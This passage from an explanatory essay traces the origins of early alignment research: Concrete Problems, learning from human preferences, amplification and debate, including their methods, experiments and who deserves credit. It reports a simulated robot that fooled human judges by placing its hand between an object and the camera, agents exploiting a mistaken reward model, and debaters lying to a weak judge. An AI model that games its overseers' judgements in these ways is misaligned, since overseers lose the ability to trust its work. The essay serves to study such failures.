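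DeepMind, Google's other laboratory, provides better evidence. It had just published *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a paper with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford on how people can interrupt or shut down a reinforcement learning agent without unintended consequences. eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems* dates the announcement to barely two weeks before *Concrete Problems*. Both Krakovna and OpenAI's announcement cite the paper as a sign of growing interest in safety. Google was therefore already willing to publish on safety. OpenAI's founding might have influenced DeepMind as well, but the open letter came before OpenAI existed. It seems more likely that the same rise in concern produced the letter, OpenAI and both papers.

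Without OpenAI, Amodei would probably still have been at Google. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that he considered joining OpenAI at the start, but was unsure and chose Google Brain. Olah and Mané would also have been at Google, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford, and Christiano at Berkeley with his grant. Most likely, much the same paper would have appeared the same summer, either without Schulman or with him at another institution. It might have been a little weaker on reinforcement learning, his speciality. It would have had one fewer institution behind it, but Google, Stanford and Berkeley would have been enough to get it noticed. OpenAI therefore made little difference to this paper, and if it sped the paper up at all, it was probably by a few months at most.

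Google has a better claim than OpenAI, since it paid three of the authors and gave the two main ones neighbouring desks. But it may not have been essential either. Olah met Amodei years before they became colleagues, while visiting the Bay Area at 19. If Amodei had accepted OpenAI's offer in 2015, the two could have written the paper from separate laboratories, as they did with Schulman, Steinhardt and Christiano. Amodei might even have found it easier to publish, since Big Technology describes his ten months at Google as a "large-company morass". But Olah would still have had to win over his colleagues at Google Brain, and the paper's first author would have worked for a competitor.

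## Did learning from human preferences depend on OpenAI?

In June 2017, a year after *Concrete Problems*, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a working method for training an AI system on people's judgements. Unlike *Concrete Problems*, this paper needed experiments, and therefore computers, programmers and people to judge what the agents did. OpenAI might have been essential in providing any of these. But half the authors worked at DeepMind, and academics had been publishing similar methods for years.

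### How the method works

Christiano and colleagues trained two neural networks side by side. One is the reward model. The other, called the policy, chooses the agent's actions. Training repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts in a game or simulation, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A person watches two clips of the agent's recent behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
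3. Training adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices the person has made so far.

The agent's first attempts are random movements, but the person's choices between pairs of them still push it in roughly the right direction. It then produces better attempts to compare.

The reward model scores each moment of a clip, and Bradley and Terry's formula converts the two clips' totals into the probability that a person will prefer one to the other. Suppose the four moments in clip A score 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8, for a total of 2.0, and the four in clip B score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, for a total of 0.5. Since *e*<sup>2.0</sup> is about 7.39 and *e*<sup>0.5</sup> is about 1.65, the predicted probability that the person will prefer A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or about 82%.

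Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. If the person picks A, the penalty is 0.20. If the person picks B, it is 1.70, and training lowers A's numbers and raises B's. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system discards a pair if the person can't tell. Since nobody scores individual moments, the model has to learn from hundreds of comparisons which moments explain people's choices.

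People sometimes press the wrong button. If A leads by ten points, the plain formula gives a vote for B almost no chance, so one careless click would carry a huge penalty. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 82% in the example to 79% and caps every prediction at 95%.

To avoid wasting people's time on uninformative pairs, Christiano and colleagues usually trained three reward models on different random samples of the choices and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it worked worse than picking pairs at random.

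### What the experiments found

Most of the experiments used tasks that already had a score. The researchers hid the score from the agent, trained it on comparisons alone, and then used the score to measure how well it had learned. In the Atari games, they blacked out the part of the screen that displays the points. They also stopped telling the agent when a game had ended, because a restart after each death would have been a hint that dying is bad.

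For comparison, the researchers trained some agents directly on the real score. Others learned from a simulated judge, a program that always preferred the clip with the higher score. The human judges were mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and usually compared a pair of clips in three to five seconds.

In eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning. Human judgements ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. With 1,400 simulated judgements, agents did slightly better on average than those trained on the real score, probably because the reward model also learned to reward whatever usually comes just before a success, which gives the agent earlier feedback. On a four-legged robot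 called Ant, human judges clearly beat the simulated one, apparently because they were asked to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

The seven Atari games were harder. People made about 5,500 comparisons for each game, and the results varied widely:

| Game | Result compared with ordinary reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | The simulated judge matched it or came close with only 3,300 comparisons |
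| Seaquest | The simulated judge nearly caught up, but more slowly |
| Qbert | The simulated judge nearly caught up, but agents taught by people never beat the first level |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Agents improved substantially with the simulated judge but never caught up |
| Enduro | Agents taught by people did better |

In the racing game Enduro, an agent acting at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so it seldom learns that overtaking earns points. People rewarded it for getting closer to the car in front. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the results, that the system failed to work at all in "a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout". On Qbert, the clips may have been too short for people to follow what was happening.

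Christiano and colleagues estimate that using a separate reward model cuts the amount of behaviour people must review by a factor of roughly 1,000. Without one, a person would have to judge everything the agent did, which is impractical for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. An Atari agent trained for 50 million steps, but people compared only 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, which cover at most 275,000 steps, or about half of 1%.

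The best-known result is a backflip by the one-legged robot, a task that had no existing score. The robot learned it from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, and about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for backflips by hand, but the robot trained on that reward flipped much less elegantly, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). They used human comparisons to teach another robot to run on one leg and an Enduro driver to keep level with other cars instead of passing them.

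The paper's authors supplied the feedback for all three new behaviours themselves, including the backflip, which Leike, Martic and Legg presented as something a non-expert could teach. This probably matters little for a backflip, which almost anyone can recognise, but the evidence that outsiders could teach an agent comes from the tasks that had scores.

The method broke down when people gave all their feedback at the start of training. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and hit the ball back and forth in endless rallies. Leike explained why in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). As the agent improves, it reaches situations that nobody has judged. Neural networks are bad at estimating their own uncertainty, so the reward model still produces confident scores, and the agent learns to pursue whatever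 the model wrongly scores highly. People therefore have to keep giving feedback during training, although they can give it less often over time.

Another failure would have happened even with constant feedback. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the judges into thinking it was holding the object. The agent had learned to win the judges' approval without doing the task. A better reward model would not have helped, because the human choices it learned from were wrong. OpenAI's researchers solved the problem in this case by drawing thick white lines in the scene to make depth easier to judge.

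### What was new in 2017

None of the main ideas was new. In 2008, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas at Austin first published TAMER, a system in which a person watches an agent and rates its behaviour as it acts. TAMER learns to predict the ratings, much as a reward model does. But it had been used on tasks that an agent can learn orders of magnitude faster than an Atari game, and nobody could watch a robot for the 70 hours it took to learn to flip.

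Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag replaced ratings with comparisons in papers from 2011 onwards. Christiano and colleagues say they follow "the same basic approach" as the later papers. But Akrour's judges compared whole attempts at a task, which would have taken about ten times as much human time per comparison as comparing short clips.

Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli had already proposed comparing short clips in 2012, and the 2017 paper closely follows their way of collecting preferences. But they assumed that the agent could start from any chosen position, and that the reward measured how closely the agent matched an unknown ideal policy of a simple mathematical form. They also never tested the method on real people.

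Universities were still doing this kind of work in 2017. At Berkeley, Dorsa Sadigh, Anca Dragan and colleagues taught a simulated car what people wanted by repeatedly asking them which of two short drives they preferred. The reward was a weighted sum of a few features the researchers had picked by hand, such as the car's speed and its position in the lane. A deep network, by contrast, can learn from the pixels on the screen which features matter.

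Christiano and colleagues scaled up earlier work on learning from human preferences. They combined comparisons of short clips with deep networks and modern reinforcement learning, made the combination efficient enough to use, and tested it with real people and on much more complex behaviour than anyone had taught in this way before. They describe their work as the first evidence that such techniques could be economically scaled up to state-of-the-art systems.

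They also tested some of the earlier design choices. People found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. In the robotics tasks, learning the reward model from comparisons worked much better than learning it from exact scores, though in Atari neither was consistently better. Clips did much better than single frames, which would have required many more comparisons.

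This was useful because many researchers doubted that the approach was practical. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalls that before 2017 most of the machine learning researchers he talked to, and many in alignment, thought human evaluations were too expensive for it to work, so they weren't interested in the deeper problems that would arise if it did. The writer Brian Christian told Wiblin, in *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, that he sees the 2017 paper as a key link between older work and modern alignment research. In the older work, a Stanford helicopter had learned stunts by inferring what a human pilot was trying to do, while the 2017 method could teach behavior that nobody could demonstrate.

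If the main achievement was to combine known parts and show that they worked, several groups could in principle have done it, which makes OpenAI easier to replace than if the idea had been entirely new. But other researchers had known about many of the parts for some time without combining them, perhaps because they thought the combination wouldn't work.

### Who started the project, and who did what

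Christiano's account suggests that the project began with him. He recalls that it seemed likely to have a large impact when he started full-time at OpenAI in 2017. He considered using only simulated feedback until Amodei, his manager, persuaded him to use feedback from real people. He does not describe DeepMind's part, so it is unclear whether Leike's team joined a project already under way or helped plan it.

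Neither laboratory said in its announcement who had proposed the collaboration. Leike, Martic and Legg called the paper the first result of a joint effort on technical safety. Amodei, Christiano and their colleague Alex Ray, who wrote OpenAI's announcement, credited DeepMind's safety team but also described the work as representative of OpenAI's own. In the paper, the authors thank both laboratories for "supporting and encouraging this collaboration". Leike told Wiblin and Harris that the collaboration had only just started and that he hoped the two laboratories would work more closely together.

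The author order fits Christiano's account. He is first, Leike is second and Amodei is last. In machine learning the first author has usually done the most work, and the last is often the senior person who supervised it. The other three are Brown, Martic and Legg, and there is little evidence of what Martic and Legg did.

Brown seems to have run the collection of human feedback, at least day to day. The contractors' instructions told them to message "@tom" if the server stopped sending them clips for more than a couple of minutes. He was clearly at OpenAI at the time, although the conference paper lists his affiliation as Google Brain. Leike, Martic and Legg placed him at OpenAI in June 2017. A month later, Amodei referred to him as "Tom Brown here" while speaking to Wiblin at OpenAI's office (*Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, 2017). The Google affiliation most likely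 comes from his next job.

OpenAI therefore probably supplied the original plan, the lead author and the management of the contractors. Amodei told Wiblin that OpenAI had about 55 staff and that its safety team so far consisted of only himself and Christiano. It is harder to tell what DeepMind contributed, but Leike's position as second author suggests that its contribution was substantial.

Leike and Christiano had both recently joined their laboratories, and both came from theory. Christiano had trained in theoretical computer science. Leike had done his doctorate under the AI theorist Marcus Hutter and then worked briefly at Oxford, as Wiblin noted in a later interview. His thesis was about AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer could run, according to the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike*. Each man had colleagues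 at his new laboratory who had built large systems, and their experience may have mattered more to the project than any equipment.

### Could DeepMind or a university have done it alone?

The researchers would not have needed OpenAI's money to run these experiments. Christiano and colleagues trained each Atari agent in about a day on a virtual machine with one graphics processor, which cost about $700 a month from Google's cloud service. Each run therefore used about $25 of computing, and the five hours of human judgement cost about $36 at the American minimum wage. A university department could have afforded even a hundred runs, which would have needed only $2,500 of computing. The larger expense was the researchers' time, including time spent on failed attempts that the published figures leave out.

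The experiments also didn't rely on technology that only OpenAI had. In 2016, Volodymyr Mnih and others at DeepMind published the algorithm used to train the Atari agents. The algorithm for the robots came from a 2015 Berkeley paper whose first author, John Schulman, later co-founded OpenAI. Google had released the software for building the neural networks. OpenAI contributed Gym, a collection of standard tasks with a common interface, but had already made it public.

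DeepMind also had people who knew the subject. Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot, both at DeepMind by 2017, read drafts of the paper. A year earlier they had co-written a study on inferring a reward from scores that people give to an agent's behaviour. Leike had worked on a related problem in 2016 with David Krueger, Owain Evans and John Salvatier, none of whom worked at OpenAI. In their version, an agent receives a penalty each time it observes its reward, so it has to decide when the information is worth having. Deciding when to ask a busy person for feedback is a similar problem.

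Later work also supports DeepMind's claim. Borja Ibarz of DeepMind was the first author of the 2018 follow-up on Atari games, and Leike and Legg were co-authors, as the reference list of *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* shows. The same year, Leike and others made reward models the centre of a broader research agenda in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. But by then they had the 2017 results to build on, and Leike might have taken up the subject because of the collaboration. If so, his later work is weaker evidence of what he would have done without it.

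DeepMind had also been training agents to play Atari games since 2013 without producing anything like this paper. But its safety researchers hadn't been there long, and Leike arrived only a few months before the paper came out. He described the project to Wiblin and Harris as a small step in a direction researchers hadn't explored much. DeepMind could probably have done the same experiments alone, but it's less certain that anyone there would have prioritized them in 2017.

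A university would have found the work harder. Academics had the basic method and could have paid for the computing, but few had much practice with deep reinforcement learning, which was notoriously unstable. Leike said an agent's final performance could vary a lot between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Amodei told Wiblin that OpenAI and DeepMind were probably the two organisations most focused on reinforcement learning. But the skills were not confined to companies. Amodei recommended Berkeley, Stanford and Montreal among the best places to study machine learning, and OpenAI already took interns from Stuart Russell's safety group at Berkeley.

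No university had published such a paper by June 2017, but that isn't strong evidence that none would have. The two training algorithms were only one and two years old, so other groups had had little time to combine them with human comparisons. Once Christiano and colleagues had published, those groups had no reason to reinvent the method.

Christiano had been writing about the idea since 2015, well before OpenAI hired him full-time. His early essay *Efficient feedback*, on the reference website Arbital, is about training systems to make decisions that a person would rate highly. He pointed out that different learning algorithms end up in different situations and so need different training data. This is essentially why the Pong agents failed when people stopped giving feedback. He also suggested saving people's time by asking them only about the most informative cases, and called this a standard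 research problem in machine learning.

That essay is good evidence that OpenAI didn't supply the idea, but not that Christiano could have built the system on his own. He had been writing about the idea for roughly two years, and the experiments followed within months of his joining OpenAI. The job gave him time, a manager who wanted the same thing, and Brown to work with. Still, he had already written *Concrete Problems* with Amodei when neither worked at OpenAI full-time, and that paper outlined a similar Atari experiment. The two could have tried it with Christiano at Berkeley and Amodei at Google Brain, and DeepMind would have been at least as natural a partner.

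Christiano believes others would have developed preference learning if he hadn't. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, that it was very simple compared with many ideas, that he thought it would have happened at some point, and that his work was "mostly a case of acceleration". In a comment under his own 2023 post, he wrote that someone was definitely going to do it sooner or later.

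He knows the subject as well as anyone, and people don't usually play down their own best-known work. But he was also answering critics who argued that preference learning had made AI more profitable and so sped up dangerous progress. If the method was inevitable, he deserves less blame as well as less credit. Oliver Habryka objected in the same discussion that people who worked on the technique had earlier defended it by saying that it might well not happen without them. He also pointed out that Anthropic was the only other laboratory focused on building more capable AI that had set up its own version between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT. But his evidence is about how slowly companies adopted the technique for language models, not whether anyone else would have done the original experiment, in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

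OpenAI probably sped up the 2017 paper but wasn't necessary for it. Without OpenAI, the paper might have appeared only a year or two later, since the idea, the algorithms and several interested researchers were in place by the end of 2016. Without DeepMind, the delay would probably have been even shorter, because Christiano, Amodei and Brown could have continued at OpenAI with algorithms that were already public. If either laboratory could have produced the paper alone, the two resemble Newton and Leibniz in Sempere's example and deserve equal shares of the credit. But much of the credit belongs to Christiano, who already had the plan when he joined OpenAI.

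## Where did amplification and debate come from?

Preference learning only works if people can tell good behaviour from bad, and the grasping robot's judges couldn't. Amplification and debate are meant to help people judge much harder work, such as an economic policy or a proof thousands of pages long. OpenAI's researchers published both proposals in 2018, but the idea of amplification is several years older, and debate grew out of it.

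### How amplification works

Suppose a person can add two numbers but gets lost in longer lists, and wants to train an AI assistant that can add hundreds of numbers. In the first round, the assistant knows nothing, so the person answers questions such as 3 + 5 without help, and the assistant learns to imitate the answers.

In the second round, the person has to add 3, 5, 2 and 7. The person splits the sum into 3 + 5 and 2 + 7 and gives each part to a copy of the assistant. The copies answer 8 and 9, and the person adds these to get 17. The assistant then trains on this question and answer, along with many others like them, until it can add four numbers in a single step. In the third round, the person can split a list of eight numbers into two lists of four. After ten rounds the assistant can add 1,024 numbers, although the person has never added more than two at a time.

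Christiano and colleagues designed amplification for questions where, unlike in arithmetic, a computer can't work out the right answers to train on, such as which of two designs for a city's public transport is better. An AI system that learned to imitate people's judgements would copy their mistakes, and one that learned from results would have to wait ten years to see how each design turned out. With amplification, a person could ask copies of the assistant which design serves passengers better, which costs more and what might go wrong with each. These questions could be broken down further, for example into the costs of construction and maintenance. Whoever combines the answers has to make value judgements, such as how much risk a city should accept, and the hope is that the assistant learns these along with the facts.

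The method assumes that a person working with several copies of the assistant does better than one copy alone. The assistant can learn even from an inefficient team, such as one where ten copies together produce an answer only 10% better than a single copy's. But some questions may not split into parts that make sense separately. Mistakes can also spread, because the person needs several correct answers from the assistant to produce one correct answer for the next round.

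### What Christiano wrote before joining OpenAI

Christiano published the core of this idea on his blog in December 2014, a year before OpenAI's founding. He imagined a person called Hugh who oversees an AI system called Arthur by rating its proposed actions. Arthur might eventually become too clever for Hugh to rate properly, so Christiano proposed letting Hugh consult Arthur while working out each rating. Arthur would be a poor adviser at first, but as training improved its advice, Hugh's ratings would improve too. Hugh wouldn't have to rate every action, because Arthur could learn from a sample of his ratings.

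In January 2016 Christiano wrote that this process, if it worked perfectly, would produce a machine that answers any question just as Hugh would if he could consult the same machine. He called it HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". Beth Barnes, who later worked with him at OpenAI, explained it to Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, using the example of deciding where to go on holiday. A person passes smaller questions, such as the price of flights, to copies of themselves, who can pass still smaller questions to more copies, and so on. No AI system could learn to imitate this endless tree of people all at once, so amplification works up to it by imitating one person, then a person with helpers, then a person whose helpers have helpers.

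Christiano wrote both posts as a graduate student. He finished his doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then went to OpenAI (Filan, 2021), so he had worked out both the training loop and its goal before OpenAI employed him full-time.

### The same loop in board games

Two other groups arrived at a very similar loop as a way of mastering games. In May 2017, Anthony, Tian and Barber at University College London described a method they called expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. It pairs a slow expert with a fast apprentice. The expert is a tree search, a program that looks ahead through possible sequences of moves and replies. The apprentice is a neural network that learns to predict the expert's moves without looking ahead. The expert then uses the apprentice's predictions to decide which moves to explore, which makes the expert stronger, and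 the apprentice learns from the stronger expert. They tested the method on Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board.

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that used much the same loop to master Go. Christiano explained the parallel on his blog on 19 October, in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. Before each move, the program ran 1,600 steps of search, guided by a network's initial guesses. The network learned to predict the move the search would choose, so its guesses improved and guided the next search better. In amplification, the assistant takes the place of the network, and a person working with several copies of the assistant can take the place of the search.

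Amplification differs from AlphaGo Zero in one important way. A game of Go ends with a winner, which shows whether the program's moves were good, but amplification has no such score, and its only standard is how the person splits questions and combines answers. A reader of Christiano's post argued that the result of each game keeps AlphaGo Zero's training grounded in reality. In a reply that appears to be his, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was better grounded and more likely to be stable than amplification, and said this partly motivated his experiments. Another reader thought the hardest part would be making the imitation step safe, since the assistant might learn something other than what the person meant to teach.

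Christiano's 2014 post came more than two years before either paper, so he can't have taken the loop from them. The two groups were working on games and would presumably have published without him or OpenAI. By the end of 2017, anyone could have borrowed the training method from the game researchers. Christiano's own contribution was applying it to questions that nobody can score. But *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that by 2018 the nonprofit Ought was also studying how people could split up hard questions.

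### Testing amplification in 2018

The 2018 experiments tested whether the loop would work without a score. Christiano and colleagues chose five puzzles that a computer can solve exactly, but used the solutions only to measure the assistant's progress, not to train it. They replaced the person with a simple program that split each question into easier ones and combined the answers.

In one puzzle, the assistant has to say where an item ends up after, for example, 20 repeats of a fixed shuffle of 64 items. The program has the assistant find where the item would be after ten repeats, then where an item starting from that position would be after another ten. The program can look up the answer when a question is simple enough, such as where a single shuffle moves an item.

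| Puzzle | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated shuffle | Where does an item end up after many repeats? | Asks about half the repeats, twice | 7,000 |
| Chain of definitions | What is the value of a variable that depends on other variables? | Asks for the value of each variable in its definition | 6,000 |
| Pattern search | What do all the entries that match a pattern add up to? | Fills the first blank with 0, then with 1, and adds the results | 10,000 |
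| Connected groups | Which label belongs to the group that contains this point? | Asks for a point on the way to the label, then asks about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps separate two points in a network? | Asks for the first stop, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |

A second network learned to imitate the splitting program and generated most of the training examples in its place. If a person had done the splitting, this would have saved most of that person's time. The puzzles began with eight items and grew towards 64 as the assistant's answers became more accurate.

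For comparison, the researchers trained networks directly on the correct answers. The assistant learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as these networks, although it needed about twice as much computing per question. The direct method used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification used only the 6,000 to 24,000 calls in the table and no correct answers to the full questions. If the same pattern holds for real tasks, people could teach an assistant by showing it how to split up a manageable number of questions, which is easier than answering them. However, Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more examples.

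The results are good evidence that training can be stable without a score, at least on puzzles like these. But no person took part, so, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, there is no evidence here that people can split up real questions well enough. The finished assistant is fast because it answers in one step, but it may have found shortcuts of its own, so splitting questions sensibly during training doesn't guarantee that the assistant reasons sensibly.

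A university group could probably have run the experiments, since the assistant was a network closely modelled on the Transformer, which Google researchers had published in 2017, and the puzzles needed no data from people. But Christiano published this test almost four years after his first post, and only after OpenAI had given him a full-time job and two co-authors.

Christiano came up with amplification and brought it to OpenAI. OpenAI may have made the first test happen a year or two sooner, but he would have taken the idea with him wherever he worked. The training loop would still have existed without him, though perhaps only for games.

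### How debate works

In a debate, two AI systems state their answers and then take turns making short statements. The judge picks whichever gave the most true, useful information. Irving and colleagues give the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, suggesting where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither side can add anything that would change the judge's mind.

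The judge has heard very little about either place, not even about Bali's beaches or the Alaskan summer. The method relies on each debater choosing its strongest objection. If Alice had a better argument against Bali than the passport, she would have used it, so when Bali survives that objection, the judge has some reason to think it would survive the others. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a novice can't tell whether an expert's move is good but can watch two equally strong players finish the game and count the score.

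The two debaters can be copies of the same network, trained by playing against itself. To reduce the time people spend judging, a reward model could be trained to predict the judge's decisions, as in preference learning. Once the system is trained, a user could take its opening answer without holding a debate.

Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving illustrated this for the Future of Life Institute with a debate about whether quantum computers can solve every problem in a large class called NP, held before a judge who knows little about the field. A debater who gives a false definition of NP loses as soon as the opponent points to the right one on Wikipedia. A debater who claims that quantum computers can solve all these problems will have to name a method and, since none is known, must invent one. The honest debater then needs to find only one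 mistake in it, and can narrow the argument down to some algebra that the judge can check.

Irving and colleagues also give many reasons why this might fail with real people. Judges may cling to what they already believe. Some conclusions rest on many weak pieces of evidence, while a debate follows a single line of argument. And training a system to be convincing sounds rather like training it to deceive. In a later interview, *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving told Filan that keeping the judge silent until the end, as in the 2018 design, was a mistake because people need to ask questions when they don't understand something.

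### Why a weak judge might be enough

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly, even if finding them takes much longer. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes everything in NP and, most computer scientists believe, much more.

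Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast algorithm, *H*, that answers yes or no. If *H* has to answer a question *q* alone, it can handle only problems in P. If an AI system may offer a supporting argument *x*, *H* can settle any question in NP, because it only has to check the argument. A second system that may reply with *y* extends the range again. The answer is now yes if

there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = yes.

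In other words, the first debater has an argument that no reply can defeat. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas of this kind can express any problem in PSPACE. A judge that can solve only problems in P on its own can therefore settle any question in PSPACE, provided both debaters play perfectly.

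Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice claims there are 26. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to 26. If she correctly gives 15 for the numbers up to 50, she has to give 11 for the rest, where there are only 10. Bob points to that half. Alice then has to split it in two, and her extra prime must be in one of the parts. After about seven halvings, she is defending the claim that one particular number, such as 91, is prime. The judge can easily check that 91 is 7 × 13. For a range of a trillion numbers, the debate would need only about 40 halvings.

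Irving and colleagues present these results only as analogies. They assume that the judge never makes a mistake and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob, for instance, can always tell which half contains the lie because he can count the primes in both.

### The digit experiment

AI systems in 2018 couldn't use language well enough for a real debate, so Irving and colleagues tried a version with pictures from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that received only a few pixels of each picture. It identified the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels of the pen strokes, and 48.2% of the time from four.

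In the debate, both players could see the whole picture. The researchers assigned one to argue for the correct digit and the other to argue for a wrong one. The players took turns revealing single pixels until the judge had seen four or six, and the judge decided which of the two digits was more likely. The players couldn't fake pixels, but they could choose ones that helped their case.

| Pixels shown | Judge with random pixels | Debate, liar commits to one false digit | Debate, liar need not commit |
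|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

The players held a separate debate over each of the nine wrong digits, and the honest player won on a picture only by beating all nine. If the judge had seen the same pixels every time, this would have been exactly as hard as picking the right digit out of ten, so having the judge choose between only two digits at a time did not inflate the improvement. The honest player gained from being able to answer different lies with different pixels.

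Much of that advantage disappeared when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and won whenever the judge guessed wrong. The liar could then adapt to whatever the honest player revealed. With four pixels, debate beat random pixels by less than 12 percentage points under this rule, compared with 37 when the liar had to name a digit first.

Even with the commitment, the liar could often pass off a 4 as a 9 or a 5 as an 8. The players could reveal only pixels from the pen strokes, so the honest player couldn't show that the picture was blank where an 8 would have had a line.

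The players chose each pixel with a tree search that tried out 10,000 continuations on the judge itself, and were not trained AI systems. The experiment therefore estimates what nearly perfect players would achieve against this judge. It doesn't test whether training would produce such players, or whether they would choose to be honest, since the researchers decided who would lie. The team also built a website where people could argue about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, revealing one pixel each. The team found it extremely difficult to lie successfully, but these games were informal and they published no results.

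Little of this depended on OpenAI's equipment. The judge followed a public tutorial for Google's machine learning software, and its pictures were a free standard dataset. By 2019 another researcher, Kovařík, had shown how to train an image classifier through debate, according to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*

### How Irving arrived at debate

In his 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Irving said he got to debate by thinking a lot about amplification, talking a lot with Christiano, and seeing the success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program.

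He had worried that amplification would be inefficient. If splitting up every question made safe systems much weaker than unsafe ones, the safe ones wouldn't be competitive. He had also been thinking about AI systems that explain their answers. If people didn't understand an explanation, the system would have to explain that too, and so on. For a long time, this seemed ridiculously complicated to him.

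AlphaGo changed Irving's mind by showing that searching through possible moves during training could make a system much stronger, and that machine learning was very good at zero-sum games. He realised that each explanation could instead point out flaws in the one before it. This would turn the endless series of explanations into a two-player game, which researchers already knew how to train systems to play.

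The debate paper supports this account. Irving and colleagues write that they "found debate while trying to better understand amplification", and show that the two are closely related. Both methods deal with a tree of questions or arguments too large for anyone to read. In amplification, a person decides how to split each question, while in debate an opponent picks the part of the answer most likely to be wrong. Irving gave the example of people who assess a job applicant without thinking to ask whether the applicant's name is influencing them. Their bias remains however carefully they split up the question, but a debater could win by pointing it out.

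Irving's description also helps to date the idea. He spoke of AlphaGo, but the original program used search mainly to choose moves during play. Using search to improve training was new in AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017. By January 2018 the debate team was having what it called useful discussions at a retreat organised by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so debate probably took shape within a few months of AlphaGo Zero's publication.

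Irving could have learned about amplification and AlphaGo without joining OpenAI, because Christiano had described amplification on a public blog and DeepMind had published AlphaGo's results in a scientific journal. OpenAI's best claim to credit for debate is Irving's conversations with Christiano. Irving told Filan that at OpenAI he, Christiano and Amodei had worked on safety algorithms through thought experiments and small mathematical models, so these conversations were part of his job. *Concrete Problems* had co-authors from several institutions, so Irving and Christiano could have met anyway, but they would probably have talked less if Irving had stayed at Google.

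An older essay by Christiano, *Of arguments and wagers* (2014), weakens OpenAI's claim somewhat. In it, he imagined two experts, Alice and Bob, who disagree in front of Judy, a judge with less time and knowledge than either. They bet on what Judy would conclude if she heard them out. If one of them won't bet, Judy can settle the matter without listening. Alice and Bob can also bet on any smaller claim that comes up, and on the claims within it, so Judy can resolve a large dispute while examining very little of it.

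Christiano's example was a dispute about the number of trees in North America. Alice and Bob break it down by country, then by region, until they are disagreeing about only a single hill. The debate paper uses the same approach for counting primes. Christiano wrote that he had devised the scheme for handing over decisions to very intelligent machines. Three years before Irving thought of debate, Christiano had described two arguers, a weak judge and a way to narrow a dispute to something the judge could check.

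The essay lacked a way to produce honest arguers. In a comment added in 2020, Christiano explained that his scheme works if one of the experts argues for the truth, and that he was counting on enough experts wanting to. Irving's version trains the debaters against each other, which would make honesty the winning strategy if lies are easier to refute than to tell. It also replaces the bets with a simple contest that researchers can analyse mathematically and train systems to play.

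Christiano might eventually have added these things himself, but he had left the scheme largely undeveloped for three years. Barnes, who worked with both men, told Filan that Irving came up with debate and Christiano with amplification, but that they were "kind of the same group or whatever". Debate seems to have grown out of Christiano's ideas and Irving's thoughts about games while the two were colleagues. OpenAI deserves more credit for debate than for amplification because it brought the two men together, although another laboratory could have done so by hiring them both.

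### What happened when people tried to cheat

Irving hired Barnes at OpenAI to test debate with people in place of AI systems. She had been research assistant to Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief scientist. In her trials, people who knew a lot of physics debated the answers to physics problems in front of judges who knew very little. The judges came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The gap in knowledge stood in for the gap between a very capable AI system and the people supervising it.

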